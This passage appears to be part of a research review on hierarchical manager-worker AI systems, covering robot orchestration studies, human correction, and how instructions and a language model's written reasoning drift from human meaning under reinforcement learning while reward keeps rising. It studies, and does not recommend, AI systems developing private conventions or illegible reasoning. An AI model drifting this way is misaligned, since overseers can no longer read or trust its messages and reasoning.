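| Screw on the plate | 60 | 30 | 70 | 80 |
| Hammer on the towel | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Pots stacked on the towel | 40 | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| All ten tasks | 48 | 64 | 78 | 84 |

On the screw task, the manager limited to subtasks did worse than no manager, perhaps because grabbing and releasing the wrong objects used up its 20 commands. Each task had few trials, and the results for the pots were erratic, so the result for any one task is weak evidence and the averages are more reliable. Most of the improvement over subtasks alone came without written reasoning, so the wider choice of commands seems to have mattered more than the reasoning.

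When a command failed, Gemini switched to a different style of command. In a scene with two bananas, a position command sent the robot to the wrong one, so Gemini gave a motion command towards the right side of the table. When "lift the mushroom up" and a motion command both failed, it gave the mushroom's position instead.

Most of the remaining failures came from the manager's poor knowledge of which commands the worker could follow. Sometimes the robot put an object down, received a correct command for the next step, and picked the same object up again. A command to move away without grasping might have prevented this, but Gemini rarely found it. Ahuja and colleagues' manager, which learned from reward, may have found such a correction in "Drop it".

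### Does the manager or the worker matter more?

At Google DeepMind, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, tested the parts of such a system one at a time. Their control loop treats each instruction as the choice of an option, which the worker follows until a termination rule returns control to the manager. Written as one policy, the system is

$$\pi(a \mid h_t, I) = \sum_{l} \pi_{\text{worker}}(a \mid o_t, l)\; \pi_{\text{manager}}(l \mid h_t, I)$$

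where $I$ is the overall task, $l$ is an instruction, $o_t$ is the current view, $h_t$ is the record of views that the manager receives, and $a$ is the action. The task $I$ appears only in the manager's term. A worker that misreads $l$ therefore has no other information about what the robot is supposed to achieve.

The main tests used a simulated two-armed robot. Short tasks required moving one object, long tasks combined several such moves, and reasoning tasks used indirect instructions such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". The standard system had a worker with three billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash as manager with its "thinking" mode on, and a timer that returned control to the manager every eight seconds. Each figure below is a success rate in percent, averaged over five tasks with 200 trials each.

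| Change to the standard system | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Worker with one billion parameters | 63.4 | 41.3 | 66.9 |
| The same small worker, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Smaller manager (Flash-Lite), thinking | 74.4 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| Larger manager (Pro), thinking | 70.1 | 53.1 | 74.4 |
| Flash without thinking | 72.6 | 47.0 | 71.8 |
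| Flash-Lite without thinking | 70.5 | 48.7 | 58.5 |
| Success detector instead of timer | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |
| Manager's own time estimate instead of timer | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |

The fine-tuned worker had extra demonstrations from the simulator used in the test, yet its success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues think that fine-tuning made it less able to follow reworded instructions. They didn't measure this directly, but the figures are consistent with it. If each step succeeded as often as a short task, 54.6% of the time, the robot would complete two steps in a row about 30% of the time and three about 16%. Poorer handling of objects alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop to 7.5%.

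A test on another system, $\pi_{0.5}$, supports the same explanation. After fine-tuning on a single instruction, its success rate under a manager fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. The benefit of a larger worker is harder to interpret, because a larger worker may also move more skilfully.

Larger managers did not consistently do better. In another model family, Qwen3-VL, a manager with 4 billion parameters reached 76.0% and one with 32 billion reached 73.3%. Thinking helped more than size did, especially for Flash-Lite.

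The manager still matters. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues also built a scripted worker that carried out short commands almost perfectly and did nothing if it couldn't parse one. With this worker, the full system completed about 95% of a set of long tasks, but removing the manager's memory or scene description, or replacing the manager with a basic one, could reduce this to nearly zero.

Information about the worker's limits helped too. Summaries of earlier attempts at the same task raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0%, while a summary of the current attempt did not help. Chen and colleagues' manager, however, seemed to learn within an attempt, possibly because it had explicit alternatives to try.

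### When should the manager step in again?

The timer and the success detector lead to different outcomes after a misreading. Suppose the worker picks up the corn after the instruction "Grasp the screw". With a timer, the manager observes the scene again within seconds. If control returned only after success, the robot would hold the corn until the task ran out of time, so a success detector also needs a time limit.

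The detector's advantage is that it doesn't interrupt a step halfway or wait after the step is finished. It did best on reasoning tasks, while the choice of rule made little difference on short tasks. The manager's own time estimates did worst on long tasks, probably because the worker takes an unpredictable amount of time. The detector's five-point lead over the timer on long tasks is somewhat uncertain because the study's tables give both 52.4% and 58.2% for what should be the same standard system.

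The detector, a vision-language model, also had the unusual advantage of access to the simulator's record of which objects were touching. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues randomly reversed some of its answers to imitate a worse detector. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success were very damaging, because the manager moved on to the next step before the worker had finished the previous one.

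Missed successes did less damage, but they may do more in practice, where errors aren't always random. If a detector misses a completed step 30% of the time at random, it will miss the same step three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. But a detector that can't recognize a screw could miss it at every check. It could also mistake something else for the screw and report the worker's error as a success.

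On a real robot, a system with a camera-based detector and other improvements put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on the right plates. A basic hierarchy placed 9 correctly, and the worker alone placed 3. The test combined all the improvements, so it doesn't isolate the detector's contribution.

### Correction by people

Instructions in words also let a person intervene without taking the controls. In *Hi Robot*, a user can say "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table. The manager normally runs once a second, but it responds to the remark immediately. It uses the camera images to connect "that" with the bowl in the gripper, then instructs the worker to put the bowl back. The worker receives this instruction but not the user's remark.

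Shi and colleagues scored the manager's instructions separately from the robot's progress. Evaluators who didn't know which system was running judged whether each instruction suited the user's request and the scene, and recorded the proportion of objects that ended up in the right place. Poor progress despite good instructions would suggest a problem with the worker, while poor instructions would suggest a problem with the manager. When GPT-4o was the manager, the fault was often obvious from the instruction alone, such as "pick up bermuda triangle".

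*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct smaller movements. A single network first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward", then uses that phrase, the task and the camera image to predict the movement. A person can replace the phrase while the robot is running. A program wrote the more than 2,500 training phrases from the arm's recorded movements, so they matched what the robot had done.

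RT-H succeeded 40% of the time on eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, and nearly every time when a person corrected its phrases live. Belkhale and colleagues then collected 30 corrected episodes per task and trained the network to predict the corrected phrases, which raised its success rate without human help to 63%.

For comparison, people corrected RT-2, an earlier model that didn't use phrases, by operating the arm remotely. After training on the same number of episodes, its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the remote-controlled movements differed too much from RT-2's earlier training data. RT-H had produced its movements itself, in response to the corrected phrases.

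These corrections change which phrase the robot chooses, so they can help only when the robot can already follow the better phrase. If "move arm left" makes it overshoot the bowl, it will overshoot whether the phrase comes from a person or the manager.

### When a sensible sentence hides a wrong action

Readable instructions are most useful when the worker visibly does something other than what it was told, as with the corn in the gripper or the swordman in MiniRTS. In one case, RT-H did worse after training on corrections because it kept predicting "close gripper" after it had already grasped a packet of oatmeal. The phrase made the problem easy to find, and Belkhale and colleagues suggest adding "move arm up" as a correction.

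An observer has less evidence of a mistake when the worker's action looks compatible with the instruction. Tests of VLAs showed that a worker that ignores its instruction can seem to obey it in a familiar scene. The Sokoban worker is even harder to diagnose because it was pursuing its subgoal. Of the runs in which the worker always pursued its subgoal, 82.9% still contained a contradiction about the scene. The observer would need to know where the worker had placed the box, which the instruction doesn't include.

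The worker may also correctly carry out an instruction that looks sensible but isn't what the user wanted. When Shi and colleagues left synthetic conversations out of the manager's training, its instructions matched the camera image but not the user's restrictions. For example, "pick up the bowl" looks fine to an observer who doesn't know that the user asked for only the rubbish to be cleared.

Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, argue that success rates don't reveal such misunderstandings and that training should directly score the match between words and movement. They trained a network on human descriptions of a robot pushing blocks to score how well a sentence fits the image and the movement. Their system produces several sentence-movement pairs for the same situation. The highest-scoring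 pair becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring pair the rejected one, and training makes the manager more likely to write sentences like the preferred one.

The worker's movements were about as close to recorded human demonstrations with the new manager (mean squared error 0.045) as with a manager trained only on human-written instructions (0.046). The new manager's sentences shared fewer words with the human instructions, and one measure of overlap fell from 0.405 to 0.300. Neither measure tests whether the sentences matched the movements better. Even when the worker received the human instructions themselves, the error fell only to 0.043. The worker also receives the overall task, so it may not depend much on the manager's sentence.

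The method also updates only the manager. If the worker takes the corn whenever the instruction is "Grasp the screw", the manager can earn a better score by writing "Grasp the corn". The instruction would then describe the movement accurately, and an observer could see that the robot was reaching for the wrong object, but the robot still wouldn't pick up the screw. If the worker also keeps learning, training can reinforce the misreading, so that "screw" comes to mean corn to the worker.

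## When do instructions change meaning during training?

A worker can misread an instruction and still earn a reward. If the manager and worker are both learning, that reward makes both the manager's choice of words and the worker's misreading more likely next time. Jacob and colleagues studied this process in a game simple enough to solve with algebra, then looked for it in MiniRTS.

### A game with two buttons

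The manager sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The worker sees the message but not the shape, and pushes a red or a blue button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Both players get a reward of 1 for the correct button and 0 for the other, whatever the message was.

Two conventions therefore earn the full reward. In one, the words have their ordinary meanings. In the other, the manager sends "push blue" when it sees the triangle, and the worker responds by pushing red.

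This is a Lewis signaling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote about such games in 1969. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes how players can learn one by drawing balls from urns. The manager has an urn for each shape, with balls that stand for messages, and the worker has an urn for each message, with balls that stand for buttons. After a success, each player adds another ball like the one it drew. Suppose the manager sees the triangle and draws "push blue", and the worker then draws red, the correct button. Both players add a ball, even though, in English, the message named the wrong button and the worker misread it.

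In Freeborn's version, the messages start out meaningless, and it makes no difference which convention the players settle on. Jacob and colleagues assume that the worker already tends to read messages by their English meaning, as it might after imitating people, and ask whether it keeps doing so.

### How a worker can lose the meaning it started with

Let $m$ be the probability that the manager sends the message that names the correct button, and $w$ the probability that the worker pushes the button the message names. They succeed if both follow English or if both reverse it:

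$$S = mw + (1-m)(1-w)$$

The appendix of Jacob and colleagues' paper maximizes half of this quantity, which affects only the unit of time. With that convention, the gradients are

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = m - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $t$ is training time, treated as continuous. (The appendix's step-by-step updates mix up the two parameters, but the continuous equations that the proof uses are correct.) The manager moves towards English if the worker reads the words correctly more than half the time. The worker moves towards English if the manager uses them correctly more than half the time.

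Adding the two equations gives

$$\frac{d(m+w)}{dt} = (m+w) - 1$$

If the sum of $m$ and $w$ starts below 1, it falls at an increasing rate. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between $m$ and $w$ shrinks towards zero. Both parameters therefore end at 0, the fully reversed convention, which is Jacob and colleagues' first proposition. If the sum starts above 1, it rises and both parameters end at 1.

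Suppose the manager starts at 0.3 and the worker at 0.6. The worker has the right meaning to begin with, but the sum is 0.9. Until one of the parameters reaches 0, the solution for the worker is

$$w(t) = 0.5 - 0.05\,e^{t} + 0.15\,e^{-t}$$

This equals one half when $e^{2t} = 3$, at about $t = 0.55$.

| Time | Manager uses the ordinary word | Worker reads it the ordinary way | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
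| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At first the manager moves slightly toward English, because the worker still favours it. But the worker moves away from English twice as fast, because the manager's 0.3 is twice as far from one half as the worker's 0.6. Once the worker falls below one half, the manager starts moving away from English too. If the manager had started at 0.41, both would have ended up using English.

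The success rate rises throughout, from 46% to 100%, so somebody who watched only the reward would see training go well.

The proposition is narrow. Each player has a single parameter, so the worker can't, for instance, push red for both messages. The drift also requires at least one player to start below one half. A manager and a worker that had both learned passable English from people would start above it, and in this game they would only improve. Drift between two such players needs a different cause, and MiniRTS seems to provide one.

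### One worker, two managers

Jacob and colleagues then add a second task with the opposite rule, where the triangle needs blue and the square needs red. Each task has its own manager, but the two managers share one worker. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the probabilities that the managers send "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square. In the second task those are the wrong buttons, so a manager that uses English properly there has $m_2 = 0$. The gradients become

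$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{dm_2}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_1 - m_2)$$

Only the difference between the managers changes how the worker reads instructions. If they start out identical, their bad habits cancel out. A manager that usually says "push blue" for the triangle trains the worker towards the reversed reading in the first task, but in the second task the same habit is correct English and trains the worker back by the same amount.

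The worker still affects the managers, however. If $w$ is above one half, the first manager learns to say "push red" for the triangle and the second learns to say "push blue". The gap between them then pushes the worker further towards English. The solution is

$$w(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(w_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\cosh\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The function cosh starts at 1 and only grows, so the worker moves steadily away from one half on whichever side it started. The managers' starting values don't appear in the formula at all. A worker at 0.6 with two managers at 0.3 reaches 1 at about $t = 3.2$, although the same worker with one such manager would have ended up at 0. (The formula applies until a parameter reaches 0 or 1, but the rest of the proof shows that the worker keeps its meaning after that too.)

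Under the second proposition, training therefore preserves the worker's initial meaning, whatever it is. It would reinforce the reversed reading of a worker that started at 0.4. The second task only changes which convention the managers and worker reach. It doesn't make a reversed language less successful, because a worker at 0 with two managers that had adapted to it would succeed every time in both tasks.

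The result also depends on the managers starting at the same value and having different tasks. If they start at 0.3 and 0.5, then in the equations the same worker moves from 0.6 to below one half at about $t = 1.25$ and then to 0. If both start at 0.3 but share the first task, they pull the worker in the same direction, and its meaning reverses as before.

### The experiment in MiniRTS

Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS to test whether this carries over to larger systems. The manager and worker first imitated people, which gave them roughly the human meanings of the instructions, and then learned together from a shared reward for winning. The manager could only pick from a list of human instructions, so any drift had to be in what the sentences meant.

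For the multitask version, the researchers created two variants of the game by changing the multipliers that determine how much damage each kind of unit does to each other kind. One worker learned in the original game and both variants at once, with a separate manager for each game. The managers started with identical parameters, as the second proposition requires.

One variant comes close to the opposite tasks in the button game. It swaps the multipliers of swordmen and spearmen, so swordmen rather than spearmen do well against cavalry. The manager in that variant has reason to order swordmen where the original game's manager would order spearmen, and the worker has to tell the two words apart to serve both managers.

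The table shows the percentage of games won under the original rules against scripted opponents. The cloned manager was trained only to imitate people.

| Worker | Manager | Standard training | Three times as many games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | Cloned | 30.3 | – |
| Joint training | Its own | 65.7 | 86.9 |
| Multitask training | Its own | 76.5 | 90.6 |
| Joint training | Cloned | 48.4 | 59.2 |
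| Multitask training | Cloned | 60.7 | 67.2 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on imitation. In one variant, multitask training won more games than joint training, but in one of the others, joint training won 82.2% of games and multitask training won 79.4%.

The last two rows show the test for drift. A cloned manager's instructions mean roughly what people meant by them, so a worker that has drifted should do badly with such a manager. The multitask worker won 60.7% of its games with this manager, and the jointly trained worker won 48.4%. Jacob and colleagues also paired both workers with managers from three variants that neither worker had trained in, and the pattern was the same. The multitask worker won 88.3%, 72.9% and 87.3% of those games, and the jointly trained worker won 74.8%, 57.5% and 73.2%.

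These differences overstate the effect on meaning. The multitask worker was a better player, and its win rate was about 11 points higher even with its own manager. Switching to the cloned manager lowered its win rate by 15.8 points and the jointly trained worker's by 17.3, nearly the same amount. Some of each drop must also come from the cloned manager's weaker strategy, which would lose games even with a worker that interpreted its instructions perfectly.

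The multitask worker had also played three times as many training games, because the standard budget was 15,000 games per variant. The fairest comparison is therefore with the jointly trained worker that had three times the usual training. With the cloned manager, that worker won 59.2% of its games and the multitask worker won 60.7%. Each figure is based on 2,000 games, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. With the managers from the three other variants, the multitask worker led by 2.4 to 4.2 points after the same number of training games.

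Longer training gave more suggestive results. Tripling it raised the jointly trained worker's win rate by 21 points with its own manager, but by only 11 with the cloned manager. Much of what the pair had learned therefore worked only when they were together. They may have given some words a private meaning, or may just have learned a strategy that the cloned manager never ordered.

### Which words moved

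Jacob and colleagues also checked the meanings directly. They gave both workers instructions drawn from a random manager and kept the cases where the instruction was to build, train, make or create a named unit and the worker started training a unit of any kind. For each unit named, they calculated how often the worker trained each kind of unit.

A perfectly obedient worker would always train the unit it was told to. Summed over all the unit names, the probability of training a different unit was 2.98 for the jointly trained worker and 1.98 for the multitask worker. If the sum covers all seven kinds of unit in the game, the jointly trained worker trained the wrong unit about 43% of the time, averaged across names, and the multitask worker about 28%.

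This is the best evidence that multitask training reduced drift, because it doesn't depend on who wins. But the study gives no such total for the cloned worker, so some of these errors may predate reinforcement learning. The worker may also train a spearman because its inputs still include an earlier order for one from the random manager.

Some words changed meaning more than others, and "swordman" in particular shifted towards meaning spearman. Jacob and colleagues suggest that spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules. If so, a worker that misreads "swordman" and trains a spearman wins a little more often, and training reinforces the misreading. The advantage would have to come from something in the game other than the multipliers, since these have the same total for both units and swordmen beat spearmen directly. This explanation also doesn't cover the worker's opposite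 mistake of training a swordman when told "spearman".

If the explanation is right, the cause is different from the one in the button game, where both conventions earned the same reward and the starting point decided between them. In this case the misreading earns more reward than the ordinary reading, so a worker can drift toward it even if it and its manager both start with good English. The manager could have fixed the problem by ordering more spearmen, and the words would have kept their meanings. But both networks are learning at once, and the reward for winning is the same whichever of them changes.

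Multitask training helps with this kind of drift for a simpler reason than the one given in the second proposition. If a worker trains spearmen for both words, its managers cannot order swordmen. This does little harm if spearmen are always at least as good, but a great deal in a variant where the two units have swapped roles.

### Shared reward and reward hiding

Both kinds of drift depend on the worker being rewarded for the overall task. Under reward hiding, the worker in the button game would get 1 for pushing the named button, whatever the shape. Its probability $w$ would rise to 1 from any starting point. Once $w$ passed one half, a manager rewarded for the task would do best by using the words in their ordinary sense. The pair that started at 0.3 and 0.6 would end up using the words with their English meanings, even without a second task.

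A mixture of the two rewards can be enough. Suppose the worker gets 1 for the correct button plus a bonus $b$ for pushing the named one. The condition for drift changes from $m + w < 1$ to

$$m + w < 1 - \frac{b}{2}$$

For the pair at 0.3 and 0.6, any bonus above 0.2 prevents the reversal. FeUdal Networks also rewards its worker with a mix of task reward and a bonus, but the bonus is for following a vector whose meaning can change.

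Reward hiding, however, requires something like HAL's checker to tell whether the worker obeyed. A program could easily check whether a worker in MiniRTS trained the unit it was told to train, but most of the game's commands are harder to check. A designer who uses the reward for winning instead doesn't have to write the check, but loses the part of the training that ties the words to their meanings.

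*Select-to-Act* doesn't reward the worker for obeying instructions, so the worker's interpretation of them could drift during training, but the experiments didn't measure whether it did.

### Does freezing the worker keep the words ordinary?

If drift comes from two networks adapting to each other, stopping one of them from learning is an obvious response. Ahuja and colleagues trained their worker to imitate people and then froze it. They argue that the manager and worker therefore cannot develop a different communication protocol through reinforcement learning. The manager has to use commands that a worker trained on human instructions can follow.

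In the button game, this is true if the frozen worker reads the words correctly more than half the time. With the worker fixed at 0.6, the manager's gradient is always +0.1, so the manager moves from 0.3 up to 1. The pair ends up using English, whereas joint training would have reversed the meanings of the words.

But suppose the worker is frozen at 0.4. The manager's gradient is then −0.1, so the manager moves towards 0 wherever it starts. A manager that used the words properly would succeed 40% of the time, while one that sends "push red" when the goal is to push blue would succeed 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning will therefore train the manager to use the words in reverse. Freezing the worker keeps its reading from drifting, but the manager can still adapt to any misreadings the worker already has.

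Real workers do misread at least some phrases in this way. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) measured how a frozen robot policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, responds to small changes of wording. The policy turned on a stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". Another frozen model, $\pi_0$, did 44 points better when "Pepsi" was written without its capital letter. Adding the word "purple" to "eggplant" raised its success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. A manager that learns from success has a strong incentive to find the phrases that work, which aren't always the ones a person would choose.

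Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such a manager in *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*. A vision-language model proposes up to 100 commands, and a Q-learner estimates from experience how useful each one is in each situation. The robot had to put a hammer on a plate and then pick up a mushroom. When a command simply named the hammer, the frozen worker took a spoon. The trained manager relied on directional commands such as "move down to grasp the hammer". Across the tasks in the study, success rose from near zero to as much as 80% after 60 to 100 practice episodes.

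This manager adapted to a misreading without misusing any words, since "Move down to grasp the hammer" still correctly describes what the robot should do. In principle, a manager could have learned to ask for the hammer when the robot needed to grasp the spoon, as in the button game, but training would not have favored this if "spoon" worked equally well.

Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) ran the larger test in *VLA Grounder*, where the manager writes its own commands. For each scene, the manager writes several versions of the user's instruction, the frozen worker tries each one, and training makes the more successful versions more likely. "Champagne glass" became "tall white glass", and "sunrise icon" became "white card with yellow sun". With OpenVLA as the worker, average success on a set of tasks with signs and symbols rose from 24.4% to 63.9%.

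Shodiev and colleagues then checked 6,416 commands from two other tasks and found that 98.89% still referred to the same object and destination as the user's instruction. Of the 71 that didn't, some confused watering cans with cups. The model that checked the commands was the untrained version of the manager, so it may make some of the same mistakes. The check didn't include the tasks with signs and symbols, where wording mattered most.

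They also found, more reassuringly, that a manager trained with one worker helped a different one. On two tasks with several objects, $\pi_0$ succeeded 26.8% of the time with its own manager and 29.7% with the manager trained with OpenVLA. A private code between one manager and one worker wouldn't transfer like this, so the manager had mostly learned to describe things more clearly.

Both of these managers had help staying close to ordinary English. One chose from a language model's suggestions, and the other began as a language model and was told to write short visual descriptions. *RLPrompt* (2022), which had no such limits, used reinforcement learning to write prompts for a frozen language model and found that the best ones were often "incoherent gibberish". One prompt for changing the sentiment of a text was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". These prompts often worked on other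 language models too, so the models had a common way of responding to them that people don't share.

A manager could therefore still develop a new protocol with a frozen worker. Ahuja and colleagues' manager probably kept to human language mainly because of its imitation loss. Their experiments can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of freezing the worker, because the manager trained on reward alone didn't find any working protocol in the time allowed.

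Some systems freeze each part in turn. In *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026), an executor first learns to follow the plans of a frozen planner, then is frozen while the planner learns. In the button game, the order decides the outcome. Suppose again that the manager is at 0.3 and the worker at 0.6. If the worker learns first, it adapts to the manager's bad habits and falls to 0, and the manager then follows. If the manager learns first, it rises to 1, and the worker then follows. It is safer to start by freezing the part that understands the language better. When the planner is a pretrained language model, that may well be the planner, and the order in *Memory Intelligence Agent* would then be the right one.

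### Words can lose their meaning inside a single agent

Drift can happen even with a single agent. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play text adventures such as *Zork 1*, where the player reads a description of the scene and picks a written action from a list. A pretrained language model turned the text into vectors, and a second network used them to choose the action. The researchers kept the language model fixed in one version and trained it on the game's rewards along with the second network in the other.

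In the second version, the vector for "bloody axe" moved towards the one for "kitchen". The two are barely related in English, but they appear close together in an early part of *Zork 1* that earns a reward. "Egg" and "nest" moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. Gruppi and colleagues call this semantic degeneration. They illustrate it with a two-dimensional plot, which can distort the distances between vectors, so the individual examples are weak evidence.

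The scores are clearer evidence of a problem. The agent using the language model RoBERTa averaged 26.9 points in *Zork 1* when the model was kept fixed and 3.9 when it was trained on the rewards. The fixed version did better in 11 of 12 games. It also kept its score when the researchers paraphrased the game's descriptions or replaced words with synonyms, while the other version scored lower.

Lost meaning can't explain the whole difference, though. In *Zork 1*, an agent whose vectors carried no information about meaning scored 24.0, while the agent with the degenerated model scored only 3.9. Gruppi and colleagues point out that when the language model keeps changing, the same description produces a different vector from one episode to the next, so the second network has to learn from shifting inputs. The poor results with synonyms are better evidence of lost meaning, since the agent whose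 vectors carried no meaning couldn't score on the reworded versions either.

The same process could affect a worker that learns by reinforcement if training also changes the network that reads its instructions. Even if the manager kept using every word correctly, the words could come to mean, to the worker, whatever happened to accompany them when it earned a reward.

The text that a language model writes for itself can also drift. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a common form of training rewards them only for a correct answer, so the message has no effect on the reward, as in the button game. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this kind of training puts no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language. Training on written examples does set a limit, because it penalizes a model for assigning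 low probability to the examples' wording.

The proof shows only that such drift is possible. To test whether it happens, Sullivan and Koller trained versions of three small models on school mathematics problems, some by reinforcement learning and others on worked examples. Other models were then given part of the reasoning, without the question, and predicted which answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from the reinforcement-trained versions was harder to follow, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

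Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn when to stop writing, while Llama and Gemma had to discover new ways of reasoning, and new uses of language came with them. This fits the results, but it is based on only three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems, and Qwen is the only example of an already capable model.

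Models from repeated training runs also read one another's reasoning. The runs started from the same model, used the same problems and differed only in their random seeds. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning had more trouble reading reasoning from other runs than models trained on examples did, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

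## How can drift in instructions be measured and limited?

In the two-button game, success rose to 100% while the words reversed their meanings, so reward can't measure drift. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three kinds of drift and proposed a way to measure each. In its experiments, one network, in the manager's role, learned to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that another network, in the worker's role, could pick it out.

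Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. One manager ended up writing "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. In semantic drift, the message no longer fits what it describes, as when a manager used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the message can be fluent and true, but the worker interprets it differently than a person would. One manager sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both of the pictures the worker had to choose between. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the worker chose correctly. The manager and worker may have come to use the sentence to mean that the hat was yellow, or even that the picture was darker.

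By this classification, a worker that trains a swordman when told "spearman" shows pragmatic drift, although Jacob and colleagues call it semantic drift.

### What each measure can detect

The usual test for structural drift is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the message. The score falls when a manager repeats words or writes ungrammatically, but "build a swordman" scores equally well when the manager uses it to request a spearman. This measure would have been nearly useless in MiniRTS, because the manager could only choose sentences that people had written.

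To measure semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues used a language model that also received the picture, and counted the words each message shared with human captions. Comparing messages with human references can catch a wrong noun in a fluent sentence. However, it requires human sentences for the same situations, and it gives lower scores to correct descriptions that nobody wrote. It also can't detect a change in how the worker interprets the message.

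The experiment measured pragmatic drift by comparing the manager's success with its own worker to its success with people. The table shows results on the harder pairs of pictures. Fluency is a log probability, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| How the manager learned | Success with its own worker (%) | Success with people (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human captions only | 77 | 78 | −8.6 |
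| From reward only, with no human language | 98 | 50 | – |
| From captions, then from reward | 82 | 62 | −442.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79 | 69 | −11.8 |
| From captions and reward together | 94 | 71 | −18.1 |
| By choosing among a frozen captioner's sentences | 83 | 86 | −10.0 |

The manager trained only on reward did best with its own worker, but people given its instructions did no better than chance. Adding the penalty restored most of the lost fluency and lowered the worker's success by three points, but people still understood the manager trained with it less well than one never trained on reward.

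Instructions may have drifted even if people and the trained worker follow them equally well. With randomly chosen human captions, people succeeded 81% of the time and the worker 74%, so the worker's other mistakes can offset any advantage it gains from a private convention.

Choosing among a frozen captioner's sentences worked best with people, but it doesn't prevent pragmatic drift. Lazaridou and colleagues had a similar manager always choose from true captions that people had written for the picture. When reward could also change the parts of the two networks that processed images, success with the worker rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%.

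Jacob and colleagues used a cloned manager as the unfamiliar partner in MiniRTS, but its weaker strategy also caused losses. Checking which unit the worker trained after each order avoids this problem, but is practical only when a single action shows whether the worker obeyed.

### A game with a correct wording for every message

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that makes drift easier to measure. One network translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. The networks first learned separately from translated talks, then trained together on photo captions with a reward for good German. The English sentence is the message, and its drift can be measured by comparing it with human translations.

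*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) and *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) later tested their own remedies on this game. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score shows success at the task and the English score shows drift. The two studies used different networks, so scores are comparable only within the same study.

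| Study | Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| | First translator frozen | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| | Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| | Task reward and grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| | Task reward and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| | Task reward, fluency and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | Before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 |
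| | First translator frozen | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| | Task reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| | Replay of human translations | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| | Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | First translator frozen | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| | Task reward only | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| | Distance penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| | Replay of human translations | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| | Seeded iterated learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |
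| | Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

In Lee and colleagues' version, joint training on the task reward raised the German score by eight points and cut the English score by more than half. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human-written English had "child". The German translator correctly translated it as "Kind" (child), although no training text had linked "punk" with children.

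Freezing the first translator preserves its English exactly, but the German score was two to five points lower than with unrestricted training. The second translator can still change, so if the frozen one had written "punk" by mistake, training would have pushed the second to treat "punk" as meaning "child".

Lee and colleagues' fluency reward was the probability that a language model trained on Wikipedia text gave to the English message. It recovered much of the English score but also filled the messages with quotation marks, which are common in Wikipedia text and rare in captions. These messages scored slightly better for fluency than those from the version with grounding, but matched the human translations less well. A fluency reward can therefore miss the same translation errors as a fluency measure.

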